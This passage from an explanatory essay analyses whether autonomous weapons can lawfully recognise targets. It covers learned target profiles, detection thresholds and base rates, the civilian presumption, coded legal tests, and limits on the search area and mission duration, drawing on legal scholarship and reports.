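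| Anti-radar loitering munitions, such as the Harpy | Radar emissions | A signal like one in a stored library | Similar radars in friendly, neutral or civilian use |
| Sensor-fuzed anti-armour munitions | Heat and shape | A hot object about the size of a tank | Lorries, buses and farm machinery with warm engines |
| Weapons with learned image recognition, such as the SPICE-250 | Visible or infrared images | An image that scores highly for a target class | Anything that shares the learned features, which is hard to list in advance |

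The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down missiles close to a ship. More than twenty other states have adopted it. Speed and course are a good proxy for a threat here because anything about to hit the ship at missile speed is dangerous, and few harmless things at sea behave that way. But speed and course do not indicate who owns an aircraft. The Patriot battery, also a defensive system, fired on its own side in Iraq in 2003.

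Sari similarly argues that the Harpy applies its operators' classification directly, because it confirms a target by its hostile radar emission, the feature that defines the target category. This holds only while the enemy alone uses that type of radar. Ukraine and Russia, for example, both inherited air-defence radars from the Soviet Union, so a match with the weapon's library would identify the radar model but not the army operating it.

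A sensor-fuzed munition usually arrives by bomb or artillery shell, scans the ground beneath it as it falls, and fires a metal slug downwards if it finds a suitable heat pattern. Heat identifies a target less reliably than a radar signal does, since every vehicle with a running engine is warm. The shape of the warm area helps to distinguish a tank from a car, but is less useful for distinguishing it from a large lorry. The main protection for non-targets is that the munition searches a small patch of ground for a short time, so the people who fire it may be able to check what is there. Treaty rules also limit the number of submunitions and how long they stay active.

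The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. Rafael says that the bomb learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then matches its camera's images against that. In standard use, according to Rafael, the pilot selects a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb, so the software recognises a target that a person has chosen. In 2019, Rafael said that each user's rules would determine whether a bomb that could not find its assigned target was allowed to attack another, and it mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. Sari infers that operators can change how much of the target selection they leave to the weapon.

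He then imagines a more independent version that searches an area for several kinds of vehicle and ranks what it finds. Unlike the Harpy, it would recognise targets by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and it would have to keep track of the chosen vehicle until impact.

### When examples replace written criteria

An engineer builds a learned profile of a rocket launcher from example images rather than a written description. People label each image "launcher" or "not launcher", and a program scores each one using a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Whenever a score does not match the label, a training procedure changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights capture whatever patterns best separated the two groups of images.

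The patterns a recognition system learns from training images may not be the ones a person would choose. If most of the launchers in those images stood on dirt tracks and most of the lorries on tarmac, a dirt track may raise the score for a launcher. The system might then correctly identify a lorry carrying drainpipes on a main road but mistake it for a launcher on a dirt track.

Any profile can be written as the set of readings *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, where *f* is the scoring rule and *τ* is the lowest score that counts as a match. For the anti-personnel mine, *x* is a single number, *f*(*x*) is the weight, and *τ* is about 10 kilograms, so anyone can see where the boundary lies. An engineer can also print out the Harpy's library of signals and look for civilian radars in it.

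For a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, *x* consists of 10,000 numbers, and *f* combines them using all the learned weights. There is still a boundary, and it is fixed once training ends, so a tester can put in any picture and see which side it falls on. But there are 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible pictures if each pixel has 256 levels of brightness. Most of them are meaningless speckle, but there are still far too many realistic ones to try, and the weights do not translate into a list of objects. Article 36 points out that the things that match by mistake might not even look like targets to a person. So although a commander can work out what would set off a mine, they cannot list everything that would set off a learned profile.

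However, a clear boundary does not necessarily make a target profile good, since the mine's profile is clear and covers nearly everyone who might step on it. A learned profile that distinguishes most lorries from most launchers could spare many more non-targets, though nobody knows in advance exactly which ones it will misidentify.

Manufacturers sometimes advertise the amount of training instead. The South Korean company Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals about nine hours of film at cinema speed, or less than four at 60 frames a second, and ask whether that is enough. The total is little help in answering that question, because frames from a few long recordings would be nearly identical, while the same number of separate photographs could cover many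 kinds of terrain and weather. It also doesn't show how many frames included buses, tractors or other likely non-targets.

The target profile becomes even harder to read if the software keeps learning after launch, because it is no longer the profile the commander approved. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a November 2022 workshop in Stockholm where 27 legal experts discussed autonomous weapons. Several considered such weapons indiscriminate by nature, however people used them. A few replied that continued learning could make a weapon more reliable if engineers tested this ability beforehand.

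### What is known about its use in combat

Reports that a drone "used AI" to hit something can describe very different events. A pilot may have picked out a vehicle on a screen, and software then kept the drone pointed at it. Or the drone may have flown into an area, found the vehicle and attacked it without anyone having seen the vehicle first. Both involve image recognition, but the weapon selected the target only in the second case.

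Much of what companies sell for the war in Ukraine seems designed for cases where a pilot selects the target before losing contact with the drone. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between them in the last part of the flight. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones offers a "last mile" module that, by its own account, allows precise targeting when the link fails or the target moves, and a firm called The Fourth Law sells a similar module. If the pilot has marked a vehicle before losing contact, a person has selected the target. The main danger to non-targets is then that the drone mistakenly switches to tracking another vehicle nearby. Wood and colleagues say that such drones will often not be autonomous weapons in the proper sense, though they keep some capacity to act as autonomous weapons.

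These product descriptions show that Ukrainian companies were offering such modules by 2025. They do not show how often units use them, how often the drones hit the wrong thing, or whether any module can search for a new target when the pilot has not marked one.

The claims about Russian drones go further but are no easier to check. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency's published list of components included a small computer suitable for image recognition. This makes it plausible that Russian weapons selected targets in 2025 and 2026, but does not prove it, because the hardware does not show what software was running on a given flight or whether an operator had chosen the target. The agency also belongs to a country at war with Russia.

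The best-known claim of this kind comes from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that the Kargu-2 drone, a Turkish loitering munition, had been used against retreating forces a year earlier. The panel said the drones had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari says the panel's account, even if accepted in full, does not establish that the drones carried out the whole selection process on board.

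That is a demanding test, since a drone could match a vehicle to a profile without doing the work of a targeting headquarters. The panel's phrase also fails an easier test, because it describes only what the drones could do. Autonomous target selection in Libya therefore remains possible but unproven. To show that a drone selected a target, an investigator would need to know which mode it was in, whether an operator had designated anything, and what it hit.

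### Why people are harder to recognise than equipment

A tank is a military objective by its nature, and its appearance is good evidence of its status. A bridge or a school may become a military objective through its location, purpose or use, and can lose that status without any visible change. Most of the experts in Stockholm thought autonomous weapons would recognise military objectives like tanks more reliably than ones like bridges or schools.

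People are harder still to identify as lawful targets, because their legal protection depends on what they are doing and on their condition. Suppose an infrared camera shows a soldier lying motionless with a rifle beside him. The enemy may lawfully attack him if he is taking aim or asleep, but not if he is unconscious from a wound. The camera can show much the same patch of heat in all three cases.

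Surrender is just as hard to measure. A soldier who surrenders wears the same uniform and gives off the same heat as he did a minute earlier. He may raise his hands or wave a cloth, but he may also be behind a wall or too badly hurt to lift his arms. A drone trained on pictures of raised hands would recognise some of these people and miss others. A weapon that misses a surrender may kill someone the law protects. The same failure matters less with equipment, because a tank whose crew has abandoned it is probably still a lawful target, and striking it may only waste a munition.

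Civilians are also difficult to classify because they lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. A behaviour-based profile that looks for people digging beside a road would match both someone burying a bomb and someone clearing a ditch. People make similar mistakes, as the soldiers in Kunar did when they thought girls cutting grass were insurgents. But soldiers can ask a neighbouring unit or wait to see what happens next, whereas a weapon can do only what its designers have provided for.

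Designers may be tempted to use age and sex as shortcuts for identifying combatants. Article 36 recalls that the United States drew criticism for apparently assuming that men of military age killed in drone strikes were combatants. An engineer could build the same assumption into a target profile, or it could enter unintentionally if nearly all the "combatants" in the training images were young men. Article 36 doubts that such markers alone could satisfy the law, and it wants states to ban weapons that target people.

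The International Committee of the Red Cross and some states also favour a ban, partly to protect people who are wounded or surrender. Other states and experts reply that the problem lies in present technology and that machines may one day match or surpass human recognition. Better sensors and more training images would probably help with visible signs, such as raised hands, but would help less where the sign is ambiguous or absent. Sending such a weapon only where there are no civilians would not solve this either, since any soldier there could be wounded or surrender after the launch.

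### Whether a class of objects is a "specific military objective"

Additional Protocol I requires that people be able to direct a weapon at "a specific military objective", however well the weapon recognises its targets. Lawyers have traditionally taken this phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target, but the people who launch a Harpy have identified only a type of radar and an area.

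According to Bruun and colleagues, the experts in Stockholm disagreed about whether that is enough. Some read the phrase as including a class of objectives. On this reading, a weapon programmed to attack tanks may attack any tank it finds. The United States takes a similar position, as long as the weapon keeps to its profile and a set area.

Others warned against merging separate targets, citing another provision of the protocol. It forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. This could rule out sending an autonomous weapon after several distinct targets in one mission.

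That provision seems a better argument against some missions than against the whole class of weapons. It applies to places with a concentration of civilians, so it has little bearing on tanks in an empty desert. Its usual example is an attacker who bombs a whole district to hit several targets scattered through it. A weapon that strikes each target separately does not attack the area between them, provided that its recognition works. But the broad reading has a weakness too, because it leaves the word "specific" with very little meaning. If any class of object counts as a specific objective, "vehicles" might qualify as readily as "tanks of this model". The standard commentaries on the protocol do not explain how specific an objective has to be, and the law sets no minimum accuracy for recognising one.

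Sari argues that the duty to verify targets applies to the actual object under attack. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. In support, he cites the protocol's wording, several military manuals and international judgments. In one appeal about attacks on Sarajevo, for example, the judges refused to infer from the character of the zones that attacks there were lawful.

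Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the law says about the target, and confirming that the object under attack is the one that was assessed. With a Harpy, people decide the legal question before launch, when they define the category of target. The weapon does the fourth part and some of the first two during flight. Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification at launch.

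The Red Cross, as he reads it, requires exactly that. If both positions were correct, no force could lawfully use a weapon that searches for members of a category. Sari avoids this result by accepting that the weapon does part of the verification. The people who plan the attack still bear the duty to verify, so they need good grounds to believe the profile can distinguish a launcher from a lorry in the area where they send the weapon. That requirement applies even if a class of targets counts as "specific".

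The same gap in knowledge affects proportionality. Sari argues that no one can fully assess it until the weapon or a person has singled out the target, because the likely harm depends on who and what is nearby.

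## How sure the weapon must be before it attacks

In the farmland example, the recognition software might give a civilian lorry a score of 0.83 for "rocket launcher". The loitering munition treats an object as a target only if its score reaches a set threshold. It would attack the lorry if the threshold were 0.8, but keep searching if it were 0.9. Somebody has to choose the threshold in advance, usually without knowing exactly what the weapon will encounter.

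The threshold affects two rates. The detection rate is the share of real targets the weapon examines that it classes as targets. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets it examines that it wrongly classes as targets. Raising the threshold lowers both. At 0.9 the weapon does not attack the lorry, but it also misses a real launcher that scores 0.85 because a tree hides half of it. A weapon could avoid this trade-off only if every target scored higher than every non-target, which is unlikely in a cluttered landscape.

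### The same weapon in two places

Suppose a weapon that searches for tanks has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It examines every vehicle in its search area once and has enough munitions to attack every vehicle it classifies as a tank.

If the area holds 10 tanks and 10 other vehicles, the weapon will attack 9.5 tanks and 0.1 other vehicles on average. About 99% of its attacks (9.5 out of 9.6) hit tanks. If the area holds 10 tanks and 2,000 other vehicles, the weapon's error rates are the same, so it still attacks 9.5 tanks on average, but it also attacks 20 other vehicles (1% of 2,000). Only about 32% of its attacks (9.5 out of 29.5) hit tanks, and the rest hit vehicles that nobody meant to attack.

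The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *π* the base rate (the share of real targets among all the objects examined), the probability that an object classed as a target really is one is

*dπ* / [*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)].

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that an object is a target after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by *d*/*f*, which is 95 for this weapon. In the first area, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 95 to 1. In the second, they rise from 1 to 200 to only 95 to 200, so the object is still probably not a target. To reach odds of 95 to 1 in the second area, the weapon would need a false alarm rate of 0.005%, which is 200 times lower than its current rate.

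A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who does not know roughly how many other vehicles are in the area. The same is true of the scores. Suppose the lorry's 0.83 came from software that engineers had tuned on a set of pictures, half of which showed launchers, and that 83% of objects with that score in such a set really were launchers. In farmland with 200 other vehicles for each launcher, an object with the same score has about a 2.4% chance of being a launcher.

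Long searches can raise the false alarm rate, because the weapon may look at each vehicle more than once, while the example assumes a single look. If a circling weapon looked at each vehicle ten times, with independent errors, and attacked after any single alarm, its false alarm rate per vehicle would rise from 1% to almost 10%. In practice the errors would not be independent, since a tractor that looks like a tank on one pass probably does on the next. The rise would therefore be smaller, but ten matching looks would also be much weaker evidence than if the errors were independent.

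### A stricter threshold or a second sensor

The engineers could respond to the crowded area by raising the threshold, but the weapon would then miss more tanks. How many more depends on how much the scores of tanks and other vehicles overlap. The table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, placed so that one threshold gives the rates above.

| False alarm rate | Tanks attacked, out of 10 | Other vehicles attacked, out of 2,000 | Share of attacks that hit tanks |
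|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 8.1 | 2 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 0.2 | 97% |

At the strictest setting, the weapon spares nearly everyone it should not attack, but it also fails to attack four in ten tanks. Real scores rarely follow such tidy curves, and engineers know least about the far end, where the rare tractor that resembles a tank would score.

Adding a second sensor can work better than raising the threshold. Suppose the second sensor has the same two rates as the first, and the weapon attacks only if both identify a tank. If their errors are independent, the pair detects 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the tanks, and gives a false alarm for 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the other vehicles. In the crowded area, the weapon would attack about nine tanks and 0.2 other vehicles, so about 98% of its attacks would be correct. With one sensor, the strictest threshold in the table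 results in equally few attacks on other vehicles but misses three more tanks.

This result depends heavily on the two sensors making independent errors. A radar and a heat camera may both classify a bulldozer as a tank, because it is large, metal, tracked and hot. If the second sensor repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, it lets through six of the 20 wrongly flagged vehicles. The weapon then attacks nine tanks and six other vehicles, so about 60% of its attacks are correct. The second sensor's agreement now multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a tank by about 3 (0.95/0.30) instead of 95.

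Testing the two sensors separately would not reveal that they tend to raise false alarms on the same non-targets, since each would still show a false alarm rate of 1%. Testers would have to run both on the same non-targets and count how often both raise a false alarm.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), lawyers then at the US Naval War College, argue that the duty to verify targets requires attackers to make full use of any sensor that would make identification more reliable. On their reading, if a weapon's sensors let it tell military from civilian aircraft, it would be unlawful to leave them off where civilian aircraft might be present. The duty can extend to equipment outside the weapon, such as a drone that scouts the area first, but only where using it is feasible. A commander may withhold the drone if the risk to it outweighs the gain in identification, or if another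 operation needs it more.

### Setting the threshold by its costs

Decision theory offers a rule for choosing the threshold. Let *V* be the value of attacking a real target, *C* the cost of attacking something else, and *p* the probability that the object is a target. If holding fire counts as zero, an attack is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is positive only if

*p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

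If a wrong attack is as bad as a right one is good, the weapon should attack whenever the object is more likely than not to be a target. If a wrong attack is nine times as bad, the probability must be above 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 99%. The weapon should attack only if the odds that the object is a target exceed *C*/*V*, the harm of a wrong attack divided by the benefit of a right one. In the crowded area, one sensor's alarm justifies an attack only if this ratio is below about 0.5. With two independent sensors the limit rises to about 45, but with the shared errors it falls to 1.5.

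In this rule, *C* averages over mistakes as different as wasting a munition on a burnt-out wreck and attacking a bus, which may kill forty people. Holding fire is worth more than zero if the weapon can circle and look again, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

The more serious objection is that the law lets attackers weigh civilian harm against military gain only when the target itself is lawful. The cost rule weighs them while the target's status is still in doubt, and its threshold keeps falling as the target's value rises, with no minimum. If *V* is four times *C*, the weapon may attack an object that is 80% likely to be civilian.

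A defender of the rule can correctly reply that any threshold short of certainty implies a trade-off between wrong attacks and right ones. Setting it at 98%, for example, implies that a wrong attack is 49 times as bad as a right one is good, even if whoever set it would not say so. But this does not answer the objection, because a person can accept that mistakes will happen without agreeing that a more valuable target justifies more of them.

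The law also doesn't exclude military value as strictly as the objection suggests. Schmitt and Thurnher include the target's military value among the things a reasonable attacker considers when deciding whether there is too much doubt to attack, along with the safety of the attacker's own forces and the chance of another opportunity. On that view, value may shift the threshold somewhat, but the law seems to forbid lowering it below some minimum, which still has to be determined. The cost rule could therefore reasonably make a threshold stricter than the legal minimum but never laxer.

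### The duty to presume civilian status

Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt whether the person is one. If there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not. States and scholars disagree about whether the presumption for objects also binds countries that have not joined the protocol. Schmitt and Thurnher think the disagreement matters little, since an attack based on an unreasonable conclusion about an object is unlawful either way.

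Schmitt and Thurnher think doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status only if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. For an autonomous weapon, they suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the same information would attack. Software could assign values to sensor data, so that a small body, possibly a child's, makes a lawful target less likely and a raised rifle makes one more likely. People would still have to set the level of doubt at which the weapon holds fire. Schmitt and Thurnher would accept more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area, and they say that forces may not use a weapon with a fixed threshold where that threshold would be unreasonable.

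For years the Pentagon rejected a presumption of protected status. In the earlier edition of its Law of War Manual, it warned that such a presumption might demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war" and would probably increase the risk to civilians. It reversed its position in 2023. The new text, reprinted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, tells commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. No later revision appears to have been published, so this is the current US reading.

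Including objects in the presumption matters for weapons that target vehicles and radars. Lawfare, a national security law website, cites an Army legal deskbook which stated that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reproduces the department's announcement, which also describes a new subsection on feasible precautions to verify that a target is a military objective.

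The manual calls the presumption the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement but does not specify how much information is enough. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – What's In a Presumption?* compares this to a criminal trial, where telling jurors to presume innocence means almost nothing until someone explains what it takes to prove guilt. According to another Lieber Institute commentary on the revision, the department had previously resisted a presumption precisely because there was no such standard. The second part of that commentary asks whether the new duty adds anything to the old duty to act in good faith on the available information. A more favourable Lieber Institute commentary accepts that attacks can be lawful despite some doubt, and quotes an Army lawyer's view that the text now reflects US practice more accurately.

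An engineer needs a numerical threshold in place of the "good faith" that a human commander can work with. In the crowded area, a vehicle that sets off a single sensor's alarm is still more likely to be something other than a tank, so it is hard to see how the alarm "indicates" a military objective. Most commanders would probably be satisfied with a 98% probability that the vehicle is a tank. The manual gives least help with the 60% probability from two sensors with shared errors.

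Any such estimate also depends on knowing who else is in the area, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who worked on that. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) describes a programme whose staff gathered information on ordinary life in combat zones. In early 2025, US Central Command warned in a memo that scaling it back would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, left only a handful of people in place, so a commander acting in good faith may now have less information to act on. The department may partly revive the programme.

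### Writing the legal tests as code

Recognising a target correctly does not make an attack lawful, so a weapon that worked without supervision would also need some version of the other legal tests. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that says US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI in targeting decisions but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

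*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes how a program might carry out the checks, based on the steps that NATO commanders follow when they choose targets. The program is only a design, and several of its parts are placeholders for software that does not yet exist.

The program first lists the available options, each a combination of target, weapon, munition and method of delivery. A distinction filter then removes every option aimed at a person or object that forces are not allowed to attack. For each remaining option, the program predicts the possible results and their probabilities, then scores each result for military advantage and, separately, for civilian welfare. It averages each set of scores, weighted by probability, so a 10% chance of killing ten people counts the same as the certain death of one.

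Five tests follow, which can run in parallel:

- whether another target would give the same advantage with less harm to civilians
- whether the harm is proportionate to the advantage
- whether any option has a better ratio of advantage to harm
- whether the option meets the commander's goals
- whether a treaty forbids the weapon or this use of it.

The program lists the options that pass all five, in order of military advantage. If the list is empty, the weapon has no lawful attack that would achieve its goals and should hold fire. The program can repeat the process whenever new information arrives.

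In an earlier version of the work, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers's *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* calls an option legal under the proportionality rule if *IH*/*MA* ≤ *p*, where *IH* is incidental harm and *MA* is military advantage. Here *p* is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage, not a probability. Obtaining these three numbers is difficult.

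| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| What is in the area and the state of the fighting | Sensors and intelligence reports |
| Likely results of each option | A prediction model |
| Minimum advantage worth an attack | The commander |
| Scores for advantage and civilian welfare | A formula people have written, or examples they have labelled |
| Highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage | People, since the law gives no figure |
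| Forbidden weapons and uses | Treaties and the state's other obligations |

No sensor can supply the last four. Zurek and colleagues consider the scoring the main technical and moral challenge, and say that equally reasonable commanders may disagree about whether an attack is proportionate. They propose written rules for the legal tests so that investigators can later see why an option passed. For tasks such as recognition, they would allow less transparent machine-learning software.

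Schmitt and Thurnher show why military advantage is hard to score in advance. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray, and a tank that is firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front. They suggest people could preset a limit on civilian harm for each kind of target, such as one civilian death for an enemy tank in intense fighting. The limit would have to be very cautious or adjustable, and the longer a weapon flies after its last update, the less reasonable it is to rely on the setting.

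The distinction filter is the weakest part of the design, and Zurek and colleagues assume that it works. They expect software to handle easy cases, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, but they don't expect it to recognise soon whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. The filter also discards uncertainty by giving only a yes or no. A lorry that is 60% likely to be a launcher passes the filter and then counts as a launcher in every later test. The program would include the danger to the farmhouse beside it in its calculation, but not the 40% chance that the driver is a civilian, unless the engineers added that possibility to the list of results.

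The order of the tests also matters. Suppose a launcher stands near a farmhouse, the commander wants an advantage of at least 15 points, and the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage is 0.5. Striking now would bring 20 points of advantage and 4 of harm, a ratio of 0.2. Waiting until the launcher drives away would bring 10 points of advantage, because the launcher may fire first, and 1 of harm, a ratio of 0.1. Waiting falls short of the commander's 15-point minimum, and striking now fails the test of minimum harm because waiting has a lower ratio. Read literally, the program's rules leave no option, although the strike might well be lawful. Kwik and colleagues say that a commander may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. The program would avoid the problem if it removed options that miss the commander's goal before comparing ratios.

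That error protects civilians, but others may do harm. The proportionality formula printed in 2023 appears to treat military advantage backwards, so an option could be rejected because its military advantage is too great. The earlier ratio does not have this fault. If a programmer copied the 2023 formula, the software would run normally but apply a test that differs from the law.

### Whether autonomous weapons can satisfy distinction

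Critics argue that these difficulties make autonomous weapons unlawful altogether, because any use of a weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones is indiscriminate. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in making this distinction. Some critics add that it requires reading people's intentions, and that machines cannot do this.

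Schmitt and Thurnher reply that this confuses the legality of a weapon with the legality of its use. A weapon is unlawful in itself for this reason only if forces could never direct it at a military objective. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq unlawfully fired inaccurate Scud missiles towards cities, but it could have lawfully fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, forces might lawfully use even an autonomous weapon that could not distinguish targets from non-targets at all, for example against a tank formation in remote desert, or from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. In terms of Bayes' rule, there can be no false alarms in these cases because there are no non-targets. This reasoning works better for equipment than for people, who may surrender.

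They also hold that the law may not require more of machines than of people, who must only act reasonably. This weakens the case for requiring perfect recognition, but it does not show that any particular weapon meets the human standard.

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, gives a more recent reply in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026). He argues that distinction binds the people who attack, not their equipment. No one expects a rifle or a bomb to tell soldiers from civilians, so he sees an autonomous weapon that sometimes can as an improvement, but the people who use it have to know where it fails.

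Wood also disputes that machines must know what people are thinking. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and software can learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag. For the wounded, he relies on the rule that attackers are judged by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that a man is helpless, while a pilot strafing the same trench cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. Where fighters wear no uniform, Wood would have the weapon treat everyone as a civilian until they take a direct part in the fighting, for example by aiming a rifle at troops. He accepts that such a weapon would fail to identify lookouts and supply carriers, whose part in the fighting is harder to see.

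The argument about available information seems to imply that forces have fewer duties when they use a weapon with poorer sensors. The rule on precautions limits this, so a commander could not choose a drone with poor sensors to avoid detecting the wounded. Schmitt and Thurnher say that forces may not use an autonomous weapon if another available system would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk.

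Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside and an office block next door. He supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the drone makes no choices, so it doesn't target a cleaner it shoots by mistake any more than the bomb would. The commander is the attacker, and directs either weapon at the headquarters with the same intent. If the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, and the commander must prefer the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

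The comparison is persuasive for that building, but only because the whole building is a lawful target. If a commander sends the same drone through a district to find fighters, each person it shoots is a separate target. Sari's view that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack would then count against using the drone. The example also leaves out alternatives such as a similar drone flown by a remote operator. If one were available and its operator could recognise the mop, the precautions that favour the autonomous drone over the bomb would favour the remotely operated drone over both.

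Some of Wood's factual claims are weaker than his legal ones. He says that machines can already match uniforms and recognise gestures of surrender, but he gives no error rates, and surrender is rare enough among the people a weapon encounters that the base rate matters a great deal. He also says that anti-missile systems target objects that "by definition" can only be hostile. But the Patriot battery that fired on its own side in 2003 was built to stop missiles, so a system can hit things it was not designed to attack.

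Wood and his opponents disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wood agrees that using some autonomous weapons in some places would break the law, and those places include his opponents' best examples, such as a crowded city where fighters wear civilian clothes. His argument rebuts the case for a ban based on distinction alone, but it does not show that a particular weapon is good enough for a particular mission.

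US policy is stricter than Wood in one respect. Under the directive, the cleaner's death could count as acceptable collateral damage if the bomb kills her, but if the drone shoots her because of the mop, that is an unintended engagement. Officials reviewing the drone would have to account for that risk even if the drone would kill fewer people than the bomb.

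## Limits on where, when and against what the weapon is used

The loitering munition over the farmland can mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher only if a lorry comes into its camera's view. A concept of employment can protect non-targets by reducing how often they come into view. The software's false alarm rate stays the same, but it has fewer lorries, tractors and buses to classify.

A rough estimate shows how much difference this makes:

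expected false recognitions = non-targets per square kilometre × area in square kilometres × number of populations × false alarm rate.

The third factor accounts for vehicles entering and leaving the area during the mission. It is 1 if the same vehicles are there throughout, and 3 if enough come and go that the total number of different vehicles is three times the number present at any one time.

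Suppose the farmland has five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the commander sets a search area of 40 square kilometres, and the mission lasts long enough for three successive sets of vehicles to be in the area. The software mistakes one non-target in a thousand for a launcher. The estimated number of false recognitions per mission is 5 × 40 × 3 × 0.001 = 0.6, or about six in every ten missions. If a fresh report of the launcher's position lets the commander confine the weapon to 4 square kilometres for a few minutes, it encounters only one set of vehicles, and the estimate falls to 5 × 4 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.02, or one in every fifty missions.

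| Mission | Non-targets examined | Expected false recognitions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 square kilometres, three populations | 600 | 0.6 |
| 40 square kilometres, one population | 200 | 0.2 |
| 4 square kilometres, three populations | 60 | 0.06 |
| 4 square kilometres, one population | 20 | 0.02 |
| 4 square kilometres beside a town, 500 vehicles in each, one population | 2,000 | 2 |

The estimate assumes that the weapon examines every vehicle once, that vehicles that arrive resemble those they replace, and that the false alarm rate from testing holds over this farmland. The average number of errors is the same whether they are independent or clustered, but the chance of at least one error is not. If errors are independent, an average of 0.6 means a 45% chance of at least one. If the lorries that the software mistakes for targets travel in convoys, that chance is lower, but a mission that goes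 wrong produces several errors at once.

The estimate also does not count harm to people standing near a real launcher or to a launcher crew that has surrendered. A false recognition leads to a wrong attack only if the weapon still has a munition to fire.

Shrinking the area can also make the weapon miss targets. If a commander picks 4 of the 40 square kilometres blindly, the weapon will on average spare nine-tenths of the non-targets but also miss nine-tenths of the launchers. There will be fewer wrong attacks in total, but the base rate will be the same, and so will the share of attacks that hit the wrong thing. That share falls only if the commander has good reason to think the launcher is inside the smaller area. Tight limits are therefore most useful to a force that already knows a good deal about where its targets are.

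### Five kinds of limit

A limit on target type works best when few harmless things resemble the target. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes an extreme case in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. The CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian objects under the sea, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and stay away. Work considers the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low. Much of that safety came from the location and the procedures, and would have remained even if the sonar had been mediocre. A limit to "rocket launchers" protects people in farmland less well, because a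 lorry full of drainpipes may also fit the weapon's target profile.

Limits on area vary widely between weapons. The CBU-105 is an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition finds its own target. One bomb covers about 1,500 by 500 feet, or 0.07 square kilometres. The LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that the United States developed to hunt missile launchers, could search 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres, which is roughly 2,300 times as much ground. With the traffic and false alarm rate of the farmland example and a single population, the expected number of false recognitions would be 0.8 for the LOCAAS and less than 0.001 for the bomb. A pilot or a scout may also be able to look over the bomb's whole area just before the attack, but nobody can do this for the area the LOCAAS could search.

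Duration matters mainly because new vehicles keep entering the area. If vehicles stay for an hour on average and the flow is steady, a weapon on a mission of *t* hours encounters 1 + *t* times as many vehicles as are in the area at any one moment. That is three times as many in two hours, as in the example, and about 1.2 times as many in ten minutes. A short mission also shortens the time between the commander's last look at the area and the last possible attack.

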